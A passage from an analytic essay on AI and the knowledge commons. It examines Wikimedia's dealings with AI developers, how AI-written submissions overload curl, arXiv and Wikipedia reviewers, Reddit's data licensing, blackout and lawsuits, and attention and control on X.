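Khattar and Kostakis don't object to charging, which they call a minimal condition for reciprocity. In their view, a deal becomes enclosure when its terms are opaque, a few companies dominate, and the community has no meaningful oversight. By that standard, Enterprise has real weaknesses, because its customers are anonymous and editors have no vote. They propose a levy on heavy commercial use, with the money spent on smaller language editions and support for contributors. They also propose limiting how much any one customer or industry may contribute to the budget. The existing 30 percent limit covers all of Enterprise's customers together, so one company could still supply most of that money.

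This is more a risk of dependence than of enclosure in the usual sense, because nobody has lost access to the articles. Access could become a problem if the Wikimedia Foundation made free bulk copying much harder while selling a quick way to do it. It has introduced new limits on how fast programs may use its free interfaces. It directs people who need higher limits to several alternatives, including bot status, which they can request for free from their local editing community, and Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges for heavy use.

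HaeB's larger concern was the *right to fork*, which means to copy a whole project and run it elsewhere. Spanish-speaking editors did this in 2002, partly because they feared ads, and HaeB thinks the possibility of another fork is probably a major reason why Wikipedia has no ads today. A fork needs the files as well as permission to use them. In April 2025 the Foundation asked crawlers to download Commons media at no more than 25 megabits a second. If the average file were 4 megabytes, copying all 144 million files at that speed would take nearly six years. The Foundation said it would allow exceptions and was considering new dumps. Keeping a free and practical way to copy everything would strongly protect against enclosure, because editors could leave if the Foundation sold out their interests.

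The Foundation is also trying to influence how the law treats AI. In October 2026 it submitted a brief in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The brief supports treating AI training as fair use, an exception to US copyright. But *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the brief asks for a different rule when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question. The chatbot would then have to follow the page's licence, which for Wikipedia means giving credit. As of early November, the judge had not yet accepted the brief.

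This division makes sense given the paradox of reuse, because a chatbot that fetches an article can cite it and give readers a link. But credit alone may not bring many of them back. Google's summaries often cite Wikipedia, yet Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that visits fell.

### Dark commons and the Paradox of Open

Tarkowski, of the think tank Open Future, and Valdelli, of the Swiss association Wikimedia CH, think that neither higher charges nor better server protection would be enough. In their July 2026 white paper, they warn that Wikipedia is becoming a *dark commons*, a shared resource that supplies AI systems but that their users don't see. Readers would still benefit from the knowledge of Wikipedia's editors, but they would get it through AI systems instead of directly from Wikipedia, and a few AI companies would decide how to select and present it.

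Supporters of free licences hoped that open sharing would weaken concentrated power. The *Paradox of Open* is that open sharing can also strengthen users who have far more money and computing power than others, because they can do the most with what everyone is free to take. An early example is a 2014 dataset of 100 million openly licensed photographs from the website Flickr, which developers used to train machine vision systems. The photographers had allowed reuse in advance, but critics later objected that the dataset's users often ignored the licence conditions and gave nothing back.

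Tarkowski and Valdelli describe three postures that the people responsible for a commons can take:

- **Defensive closure** restricts access to protect the resource. It can reduce the load on servers, but it also shuts out legitimate users and can't recall text that companies have already copied.
- **Passive acceptance** keeps everything open and trusts that wide reuse will do good overall. It fits Wikipedia's original ideals but does nothing to bring readers or money back.
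- **An active stance** keeps the commons open while negotiating what AI companies should return and supporting AI development that serves the commons.

They prefer the active stance, and companies need not contribute money. AI companies could tell editors what people ask about, which answers users rate poorly, and where Wikipedia has little to offer. Editors could use this information to decide what to write next. Fono and colleagues proposed a similar exchange for Stack Overflow.

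Their mission for 2030 is for Wikimedia to work with public AI developers and other partners to build and govern the AI tools people use to produce and access shared knowledge. Wikimedia would also remain one of the main places people go for information. Half of the plan covers rules on credit, reciprocity and the technical protocols that AI systems use, and the rest covers Wikimedia data services and applications, along with help for others to build public models.

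The Wikimedia Foundation cannot use permission to copy Wikipedia as leverage in negotiations, because the licence already grants it. The Foundation can still offer fresh data, a dependable service and the use of a trusted name, and it may gain a legal right to credit when chatbots fetch pages. These help it bargain over money and attribution, but they are less likely to persuade Google to redesign its results page so that more people click through to other sites.

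The white paper also overstates the urgency when it presents Stack Overflow's collapse as what will happen to Wikipedia if Wikipedia does nothing. A question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution, so the site immediately loses one when someone asks a chatbot instead. Most Wikipedia readers contribute nothing on a given visit, so losing them does harm more slowly, through fewer new editors and donations. Stack Overflow's monthly questions have fallen by about 99 percent since their peak, while Wikipedia's human page views were falling by about 12 percent a year in early 2026. The slower decline gives Wikipedia more time, but it may also make the damage harder to notice.

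### Wikipedia by Ostrom's principles

Wikipedia follows most of Ostrom's eight principles in its dealings with editors, but few in its dealings with AI developers.

| Principle | Among editors | With AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Mostly met: anyone may edit, but administrators can block accounts | Not met: many crawlers hide who they are |
| Rules that fit, with heavier users contributing more | Partly met: each language edition sets many of its own rules | Partly met: Enterprise customers pay, while other heavy users may not |
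| A say in the rules | Met for articles, much less so for the Foundation's spending | Not met: Google and AI developers design their products alone |
| Monitoring by users | Met: anyone can inspect the history of an article | Partly met: staff can watch the servers but not how a model uses the text |
| Penalties that rise | Met: warnings usually come before short blocks and long bans | Partly met: the Foundation can slow or block crawlers, but missing credit may require a lawsuit |
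| Quick, cheap disputes | Mostly met: discussion pages, and elected arbitrators on the largest editions | Not met: the *New York Times* case began in December 2023 |
| Freedom to organise | Met: editors govern the content and may fork the project | Partly met: they may organise, but no AI company has to negotiate with them |
| Layers of organisation | Met: language editions, national associations and the Foundation | Not met: no body brings editors and AI developers together to agree on rules |

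Editors' control has limits even inside Wikipedia. In June 2026 The Signpost (2026) reported the end of Community Tech, a development team that had supported volunteers. The editors' strongest protection is that the Foundation needs them to write and check the articles. They also keep control of what goes into the articles. Wales said in June 2026 that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

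Monitoring may be the most important gap. The farmers Ostrom studied kept to the rules partly because they could see their neighbours doing so. An AI developer that slows its crawler or pays for Enterprise can't easily check whether its competitors are doing the same, especially since customers may be anonymous and crawlers can pass for human readers. Publishing the names of paying customers and the traffic of the largest crawlers would let companies and editors see who was contributing, although disguised crawlers would still be missing.

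## Machine-written submissions to open-source projects and science

The Wikimedia Foundation can buy more server capacity to replace what crawlers use up, but AI-written bug reports, research papers and encyclopedia articles use up the time of the people who check them, many of whom are volunteers.

### Benkler's account of peer production

In 2002 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler tried to explain how scattered volunteers had built Linux, a free operating system that could compete with Microsoft's Windows. Economists usually divide production between markets, where prices guide people, and firms, where managers do. Benkler's article *Coase's Penguin* argued that peer production, in which volunteers choose their own tasks, can beat both when a project needs many small contributions from people with different expertise. One reason is that volunteers know their own skills and can pick tasks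 that suit them, while a manager has to find out who is good at what. Williams, who applied the theory to AI in October 2026, notes that Benkler's most important example was science, because researchers largely choose their own problems and add the results to a shared literature.

But people can misjudge their own skills, and some join only to take advantage of the others. Successful peer production therefore has a step called integration, in which somebody accepts or rejects each contribution. On an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a proposed change into the code. In science, peer review serves this purpose. Integration has to take little effort, because otherwise the work of checking contributions cancels out the benefit of getting them for free.

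### When writing is cheaper than checking

Suppose a project's volunteers have 20 hours a week to check submissions, and each submission takes an hour. Twenty arrive each week, ten of them good, so the volunteers check them all and accept ten. AI tools then make submissions so easy to write that 100 arrive each week, 15 of them good. If the volunteers check 20 at random, they find three good ones on average. The project now receives more good work than before but accepts less than a third as much, and 80 submissions a week go unread.

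Authors have little reason to submit fewer papers. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 20 hours of effort to its author. If writing it takes ten hours, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 50 percent. If AI cuts the writing to six minutes, a 0.5 percent chance is enough, but each submission still takes an hour of a volunteer's time. As on Hardin's pasture, the person who benefits leaves most of the burden to others.

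Better submissions would not clear the queue either. If all 100 were good, the volunteers would accept 20 and leave 80 waiting.

### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, and by mid-2025 it had spent more than $90,000 on 81 genuine ones. Then its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reported that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were worthless AI output, or "slop", and only about 5 percent described real vulnerabilities. About two reports a week were arriving.

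curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April slop was no longer a problem and 15 to 16 percent of reports were genuine, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Ending the payments may have helped, because it removed a reason to gamble on a bad report. But AI tools had also improved, and in an informal poll people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. curl's own rule was therefore probably not the main cause.

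The number of reports kept rising, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day, as Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026). If 15 percent of seven reports a week were genuine, the project was learning of about one real vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025. Finding these vulnerabilities makes curl safer, but for each one the maintainers have to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever and worried about the rest of the team. The maintainers can't safely ignore the reports, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

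curl's problem thus changed within a year from pollution to overuse. The reports that now exhaust the maintainers are ones the project wants.

### arXiv's limits

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support requests, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Within a year arXiv adopted four restrictions:

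- On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them.
- From 21 January 2026, first-time submitters needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until then an email address at a university or similar institution had been enough, Library Learning Space (2026) reports.
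- In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors whose papers contain unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as citations of papers that don't exist.
- On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once.

The October limit is aimed at a small group of authors who submit many poor papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that these authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit. The astronomy blogger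 telescoper (2026) points out that members of large collaborations can get around the limit by taking turns submitting, because a paper counts only against the person who submits it.

Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' spare time, rather than the amount of research people do, now determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's submission limit. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out a reasonable rate.

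The suspensions target a failure that is easy to prove, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Williams cites a 2026 study by Ansari that catalogued 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The study shows that fabricated citations get past expert reviewers, but not how common they are. Williams also cites a count by Spick and colleagues of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025, though that count alone doesn't show how many of them AI wrote.

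Research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

### Wikipedia's ban

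arXiv lets researchers use AI if they disclose it and the work is good enough. English Wikipedia is much stricter. On 20 March 2026 its editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles, according to Quartz. The earlier rule had only covered new articles written from scratch, as Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, explains. Editors may still use AI to polish their own writing, provided it adds no content, and to translate from a language they know well enough to check the result.

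The new policy's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Reports about such text had also been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. A ban can save reviewers time because an editor who knows AI wrote an article can remove it without checking every sentence.

However, it is often hard to know whether an AI model wrote a text. The policy warns editors not to rely on style alone, because some people naturally write like an AI model. A detector can help narrow the search. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, ran a detector on 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. The detector flagged 178, or about 6 percent. A flag is evidence that AI wrote the text, but it doesn't show whether the text is accurate, so someone still has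 to compare the article with its sources.

### Williams's argument for a new enclosure

Williams thinks that, besides creating extra work for reviewers, AI threatens science by making its enclosure feasible for the first time. In this account, AI companies turn the common wealth of human writing into private gain, and their products damage the communities that maintain it. Whether enclosure follows is a political question, though Williams thinks the economic incentives favor it.

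The charge of private gain draws on research by Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated that paying for the work of writing the training text would be the largest cost of building a model. AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while Williams puts the amount paid to authors in the low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books. People have always profited from the commons, for example by making films about Sherlock Holmes, but only AI lets a company exploit nearly all of it at once.

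A model can't exist without both training text and computing, so neither has an obvious share of its value. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate therefore doesn't support Williams's inference that most of the value comes from the text. The comparison with land is also weak here, because scientists can still read the same papers on arXiv after a company has trained a model on them. Williams concedes that, in a limited view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched.

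AI companies also add to the literature. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45 percent, or some 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). These take mathematicians far less time than the same number of ordinary papers, but people still have to understand the results before building on them. At arXiv's limit of two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit all 722.

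Williams accepts that AI companies give something back and considers comparing them to fertiliser companies, which sell farmers a useful product. Williams thinks the difference is that most research is not done for profit, while AI companies seek fortunes. But a company's motive matters little to a mathematician who can read its proof for free.

It matters more who decides what to publish next. Since the model is unreleased, OpenAI chooses which problems it works on and whether to publish the answers. Williams observes that commercial publishers have long tried to own every stage of research, but never controlled the researchers who write the papers. A company whose private model wrote much of the literature would control the writing too. If it then withheld results or sold access to them, the comparison with enclosure would be much stronger. OpenAI released these manuscripts for free.

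The evidence is better for the damage to communities, since curl, arXiv and Wikipedia all report overloaded reviewers. Williams says the effects on volunteers' motivation are dire, but gives no figures for how many have left. Williams also says AI causes "mass incompetence", which fits the reports submitted to curl in 2025 but not those in 2026.

### Whom each remedy shuts out

Limits on submissions work best when a few people send most of the poor ones. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, will let each author submit at most 20 papers to its 2027 meeting. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the limit affects almost nobody. A stricter rule lets each author submit only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and about 40 percent of those came from people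 who had submitted several, so the rule would have affected at most about 8 percent of all submissions.

The second rule is partly a reputation requirement, like arXiv's endorsements. Reputation predicts quality to some extent. Of the papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, ICLR rejected a quarter before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee. But some were excellent, and the organisers acknowledge that the rule may hold back experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good work. Endorsements make it similarly difficult for a capable person who knows nobody in the field. ICLR's rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade co-authorship.

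A submission fee would discourage people from submitting work that has little chance of acceptance. In the earlier example, where an accepted paper is worth 20 hours of effort, a fee worth two hours would deter authors with less than about a 10 percent chance. It would also shut out researchers without funding unless they could get a waiver. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, warns of a conflict of interest when authors pay the journals that certify their work. Companies also pay the agencies that rate their credit, and those agencies gave informative ratings for decades before failing badly on complex financial products. Charging for every submission, accepted or not, would at least remove the reward for accepting bad papers. curl reduced the incentive to submit by ending its payments for bug reports, which mainly affects people who look for bugs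 to earn money.

Automated checking is most useful where there is a definite right answer, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether code runs. Lovén argues that when the question is whether an argument is convincing, AI helps writers as much as it helps screeners. AI scans of curl led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. But when a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May 2026, the curl team spent several hours checking them and found that only one was real. Automated checks can also reject honest authors whose writing resembles AI output, and the cost of setting them up is hardest on poorer institutions.

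Paying for more reviewers excludes nobody, but it needs funding. Stenberg asks companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can hire developers, but expects little to change. For science, Lovén proposes that research funders pay for checks that journals and conferences would share, and that universities count this checking work when they hire. Lovén expects that too few researchers will volunteer otherwise.

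## Reddit and the sale of users' discussions

Reddit is a discussion website with hundreds of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on its own subject. According to Reddit, users had written more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023. The company considers this writing a foundation of many leading language models.

Users write Reddit's posts and decide by voting which ones appear at the top. Volunteer moderators write and enforce each forum's rules. The company pays for the servers and software, sets the terms for the whole site and sells the advertising. In 2022 Hanlin Li and colleagues estimated that moderators worked a total of at least 466 hours a day, worth about $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour. The researchers counted only actions recorded in moderation logs, so the real figure is higher.

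Reddit's users own their posts, but the user agreement gives Reddit a permanent, royalty-free licence that they can't revoke and that Reddit may pass on to others (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). The licence is non-exclusive, so a user could also sell a comment to an AI developer, but few developers want a single comment. A thread may have fifty authors, most of them using pseudonyms, and a developer who wanted to license it from them would have to find all fifty. Reddit's user agreement solves this anticommons problem by collecting every permission in one place, which also makes Reddit the only practical seller.

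### Self-government inside a forum

A well-run subreddit follows several of Ostrom's principles. Its rules can suit its subject. AskHistorians, for example, removes short, unsupported answers that would be fine elsewhere. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both AskHistorians and AskScience have banned AI-written submissions. Users enforce the rules themselves. Penalties often start with a deleted post and rise to a temporary ban, then a permanent one. The paper also cites research showing that when moderators or bots explain why they removed a post, users understand the rules better and have fewer posts removed later.

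Ordinary members have less say in making the rules. Whoever starts a subreddit becomes its first moderator and chooses the others. Some subreddits hold votes, but the moderators usually decide whether to hold one and what to do with the result. A user can appeal a ban for free, though often to the same moderators who imposed it.

Reddit mostly does not meet the principles at the company level. Users have no vote on the site's terms, the price of access or the sale of data. The company can also replace any forum's moderators, so their freedom to organise lasts only as long as the company allows it. The Philippine irrigators built their federation up from nine local associations, whereas Reddit's top layer is a company that answers to its shareholders.

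### The charges and the blackout

For years Reddit gave programmers free access to its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts and send commands. They used it to build phone apps, moderation tools and research archives. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of the API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that Reddit didn't need to give such valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

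The price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests also applied to small developers. Apollo, an app for reading Reddit, had made 7 billion requests in a month, which at that price would have cost $1.68 million, or about $20 million a year. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, was paying the image host Imgur $166 for 50 million requests, and Reddit wanted $12,000 for the same number. If Imgur's price was close to the cost of serving requests, Reddit was charging for much more than its servers. Part of the difference covered lost advertising revenue, because Apollo's users didn't see Reddit's ads.

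On 12 June 2023 moderators made more than 8,000 subreddits private. Most planned to reopen after 48 hours, and Huffman told staff that the protest would pass. When some forums stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them. Most then reopened, though a few protested in other ways. The pictures forum allowed only images of the comedian John Oliver after its members voted to do so. Reddit removed some moderators and did not lower the price. Apollo closed on 30 June, and Reddit began charging the next day.

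Huffman compared the moderators to landed gentry because the first people to arrive in a forum keep control of it and choose their successors. He suggested letting users vote moderators out. His criticism of how moderators get their positions is fair, but it applies even more strongly to the company, which users can't vote out.

### Licences for some, a closed door for others

In January 2024 Reddit signed data-licensing deals worth $203 million in total, according to Fortune (2024). 404 Media found in the company's stock-market filing that the contracts ran for two to three years, and cited a Reuters report that Google was paying $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a deal that May for an undisclosed price. The Google and OpenAI deals also put Reddit discussions into Google's search results and ChatGPT's answers.

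Reddit then told most other crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit but can't stop them from visiting others. SerpApi, a company that sells data copied from search results, alleges that since 1 July 2024 Reddit has served Google a version that permits crawling and everyone else a version that forbids it. Three days after the change, a consultant used a Google testing tool to fetch the file as Google's crawler receives it, and found that it still allowed indexing. Rijo lists Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant among the search engines that lost access to new discussions. Reddit said the reason was that some search engines wouldn't make enforceable promises about how they used its content for AI.

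Researchers had already lost a major source in 2023, when Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts, and later restored it only for moderators. Reddit has since invited academics to apply for data directly, which lets the company decide who may study it. In June 2024 it promised that the Internet Archive could keep crawling its site, but in August 2025 it restricted the Archive to little more than the home page. Reddit said AI companies were taking its posts from the archived copies and that the Archive kept posts users had deleted. Some news sites have blocked the Archive too. Someone who once asked about an addiction may have good reason to want the post deleted, but the restriction also stops historians from seeing what people discussed.

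### What the data earns

Reddit doesn't report data-licensing revenue separately. It falls under "other revenue", which also includes premium subscriptions, so that line gives an upper limit.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $585 million | $895 million |
| Advertising | $549 million | $847 million |
| Other revenue | $36 million | $48 million |

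The 2025 figures come from PPC Land. The 2026 revenue total comes from Reddit's shareholder letter, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026), and the advertising revenue comes from Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). Subtracting advertising revenue from the total leaves $48 million, so licensing brings in at most 5.4 percent of revenue. Its share has probably fallen since 2025 because advertising is growing faster.

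Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the latest quarter. If it had divided the $48 million from licensing among them, each would have received 37 cents, or about $1.50 a year at that rate. Advertising brought in $6.50 per daily user that quarter. The licensing money matters to the company, but even if Reddit gave all of it to contributors, most would gain little.

Google is a customer of Reddit and also sends it many of its readers. Visits from search fell by an average of more than a million a week in October 2026. Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if this continued. Reddit has fewer alternatives to Google because it has kept other search engines out.

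### Suing over posts that other people own

Because users hold the copyright in their posts, Reddit can't simply sue a company for copying them. Its two main lawsuits rely on other legal theories.

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court. It alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site 100,000 times and took posts for training in breach of the user agreement. It also alleges that Anthropic burdened Reddit's servers, profited unjustly, interfered with the site's privacy promises to users, and claimed to obey robots.txt while ignoring it. Anthropic denies wrongdoing.

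Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. US copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights as copyright, but not those that depend on an extra element. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found an extra element in all five of Reddit's claims and sent the case back to state court. In the contract claim, for instance, the extra element was the user agreement's limits on how visitors may access the site, which copyright does not restrict.

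That ruling decided only which court should hear the case. It could still matter a great deal because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. An AI developer could be allowed by copyright law to train on a post and still owe Reddit damages for how it got the post. A website's terms would then give its owner control over writing that belongs to other people.

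Reddit filed the second suit in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity and three companies that supply data or the means to collect it, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that they took its posts from Google's search results by getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots. US law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit doesn't need to own the copyright.

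Perplexity replied that merely buying scraped data is not illegal. On 31 July 2026 a federal court in New York let most of the case go ahead, finding it plausible that Perplexity had run the searches itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court accepted three kinds of possible harm to Reddit:

- Reddit holds the copyright in tens of thousands of posts that it wrote itself.
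- Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence if it could get the posts another way.
- Copying around Reddit's controls undermines the deletion feature, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as trauma and addiction.

The New York court dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because it considered them copyright claims in substance. The California judge had let claims with the same names survive. The facts differ, since Anthropic allegedly broke Reddit's terms on Reddit's own site, but the distinction between the two rulings is hard to define.

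The New York ruling also favours companies that sell their data. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* notes that the court gave weight to the detailed restrictions in Reddit's licences. A site that had left the same posts open to everyone would have had fewer grounds to sue.

SerpApi responded in August 2026 with counterclaims accusing Reddit of breaking US antitrust law by shutting out every search engine but Google. It argues that Reddit's motive was commercial, because SearchGuard did not exist until January 2025, six months after the lockout began. The case was still at an early stage in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up its choice of law firm after Reddit objected, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. No court has decided whether any of these companies broke the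 law.

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, calls the second suit an attack on the open internet. He objects that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts and that SerpApi was copying Google's pages, not Reddit's. He also warns that barriers meant to make AI companies pay lock out everyone else too. SerpApi's founder also argues, in a statement carried by The Salem News, that the posts belong to the people who wrote them. But SerpApi sells access to those posts without paying their writers either.

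### What contributors gained

Reddit's best argument for licensing is that it can protect users. Its chief legal officer told Fortune (2025) that the agreements let the company enforce users' right to delete their content, protect their privacy and stop buyers from using the data to spam them. A company that copies posts without a licence has made no such promises. These protections are worth having, but users depend on Reddit to enforce them, and deleting a post doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

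Users received no share of the licensing revenue, but when Reddit went public in March 2024, it let selected users and moderators buy shares at the offer price of $34. The shares closed at $50.44 on the first day, so someone who bought 100 for $3,400 could have made $1,644. The offer benefited people with money to invest, but it gave them almost no say in how the company was run. Reddit's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2024) offered Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the Class B shares that insiders held carry ten.

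The blackout showed that moderators had some bargaining power but not enough to change the price. As they prepared to close their forums, Reddit exempted non-commercial apps for disabled users and promised that moderation tools would stay free. The closure itself won much less, because moderators could hide the discussions but not take them away, and the company could replace anyone who refused to reopen. In autumn 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get permission before making a public forum private, evidently because it thought another blackout would be damaging.

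Reddit's users also had little leverage from threatening to leave. Wikipedia's editors may copy the whole encyclopedia and run it elsewhere, but a Reddit user may take only their own posts from a conversation. The social ties that probably helped Reddit's programming forums stay active after ChatGPT's release also make it hard for any one member to leave. The moderators did not ask for a share of the data revenue in 2023. Users would need an organisation to bargain for a share on their behalf, such as a data trust or cooperative.

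### Whether this is enclosure

Whether this counts as enclosure depends on what other people could do before and can't do now. Reddit always owned the servers, but English commons had owners too, and enclosure ended other people's rights to use the land.

Readers and writers have lost little, since they can still use the site for free, but app developers, researchers, archivists and rival search engines have lost a great deal. "Enclosure" describes their loss fairly well, except that a commoner had a right to graze that a court might uphold, while a developer had only permission that the company could withdraw.

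Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, distinguish two kinds of enclosure. In *extractive enclosure*, dominant technology firms take public knowledge as free raw material for products they control. In *defensive enclosure*, content holders restrict access to prevent others from taking what they hold. Reddit presents its restrictions as defensive, and they partly are, because companies copied discussions from the site without asking. But Reddit's users wrote those discussions and received hosting, not money, in return, while Reddit sells two of the largest AI developers access to them.

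## X and the private ownership of public debate

X, known as Twitter until 2023, is a social network on which people post short messages and reply to one another in public. Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion in October 2022. Like Reddit, X hosts posts that its users wrote and still own. Reddit sells its users' discussions to AI developers, whereas X now belongs to a company that builds AI models. That company ranks the posts, sets the rules for users and can train a chatbot on what they write.

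Whether debate on X is a commons depends on what its users share. They may share their attention, which posters, advertisers and platforms can overuse. They may also share a place to speak and be heard, which an owner can enclose.

### Attention as an overused resource

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, argue that attention is a commons because it is rival and hard to protect. People can't easily ignore a notification or someone shouting beside them. The trade in attention is older than the internet. In Paris in 1836, the newspapers *La Presse* and *Le Siècle* charged half as much as their competitors because they also sold advertising space.

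Belgroun and colleagues propose a tax on capturing attention, similar to the charge on Hardin's pasture. Platforms would pay for the damage that compulsive use does to people's health, independence and politics. But nobody knows how much damage an hour of scrolling does, and Belgroun and colleagues partly justify the tax by the principle that governments may act before the science is certain.

The political scientist Farrer (2024), in *To Solve Democracy’s Problems, Look to Natural Resource Management*, applies the tragedy of the commons to politics. Politicians and campaigners compete for attention with ever more sensational messages. Some people, about a third of Americans by Farrer's estimate, stop listening. Those who keep listening, about a quarter, become more partisan.

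Suppose ten charities write to the same supporters, who read 20 messages a week. If each charity sends two a week, supporters read them all. If one charity doubles its output to four, supporters receive 22 messages and read about 3.6 from that charity, but only 1.8 from each of the others. The others therefore double their output too. Supporters again read two messages from each charity, but they now receive 40 a week, and some may unsubscribe.

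Farrer proposes that the competitors negotiate their own limits, as Ostrom's fishers did. Allied groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club could agree not to exhaust the supporters they share, and candidates could extend the "clean campaign" pledges that many US states already offer. This might work for ten charities, but it is much less likely to work on X, where anyone can open an account and ignore the agreement. Farrer also concedes that many politicians don't plan far enough ahead to benefit from restraint. The essay doesn't establish that competition for attention caused the apathy and partisanship it describes.

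X's owner has a reason to limit spam, which could drive readers away, just as the sole owner of a pasture has a reason to limit the herd. But X competes with other apps, television and sleep for people's time, and in that respect it is like one of many herders sharing a pasture. Its owner gains from holding people's attention longer, even when they would have preferred to spend it elsewhere.

### A place to be heard

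Belgroun and colleagues claim that attention is hard to protect, but they make an exception for platforms, which can keep someone from reaching an audience by banning them or moving their posts down the feed. Platforms could use this power to prevent the overuse of attention, but it also lets them decide who gets heard.

Under its policy of "freedom of speech, not reach", Musk's X leaves some posts on the site but restricts how widely they spread. Anyone who looks for such a post can find it, but few people will see it. On this view, enclosure means that one owner controls the ranking, the rules and access to the record of what people said.

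Users of Twitter, now X, never had a right to use it in the way that commoners had a right to use common land, but they came to depend on it because their readers were there. For example, a politician who leaves X can keep all their old posts but can't take their audience to another platform.

### The public square and the editor

The US Supreme Court has described social media both as a public place and as something closer to a newspaper. The first description comes from *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that admit children, and had prosecuted more than 1,000 people. Packingham's offence was a Facebook post celebrating a good result in traffic court. The Court struck down the law because it kept people from "speaking and listening in the modern public square". *First Amendment* (2017), a comment in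 the *Harvard Law Review*, notes how fully the Court committed to treating the internet as a space.

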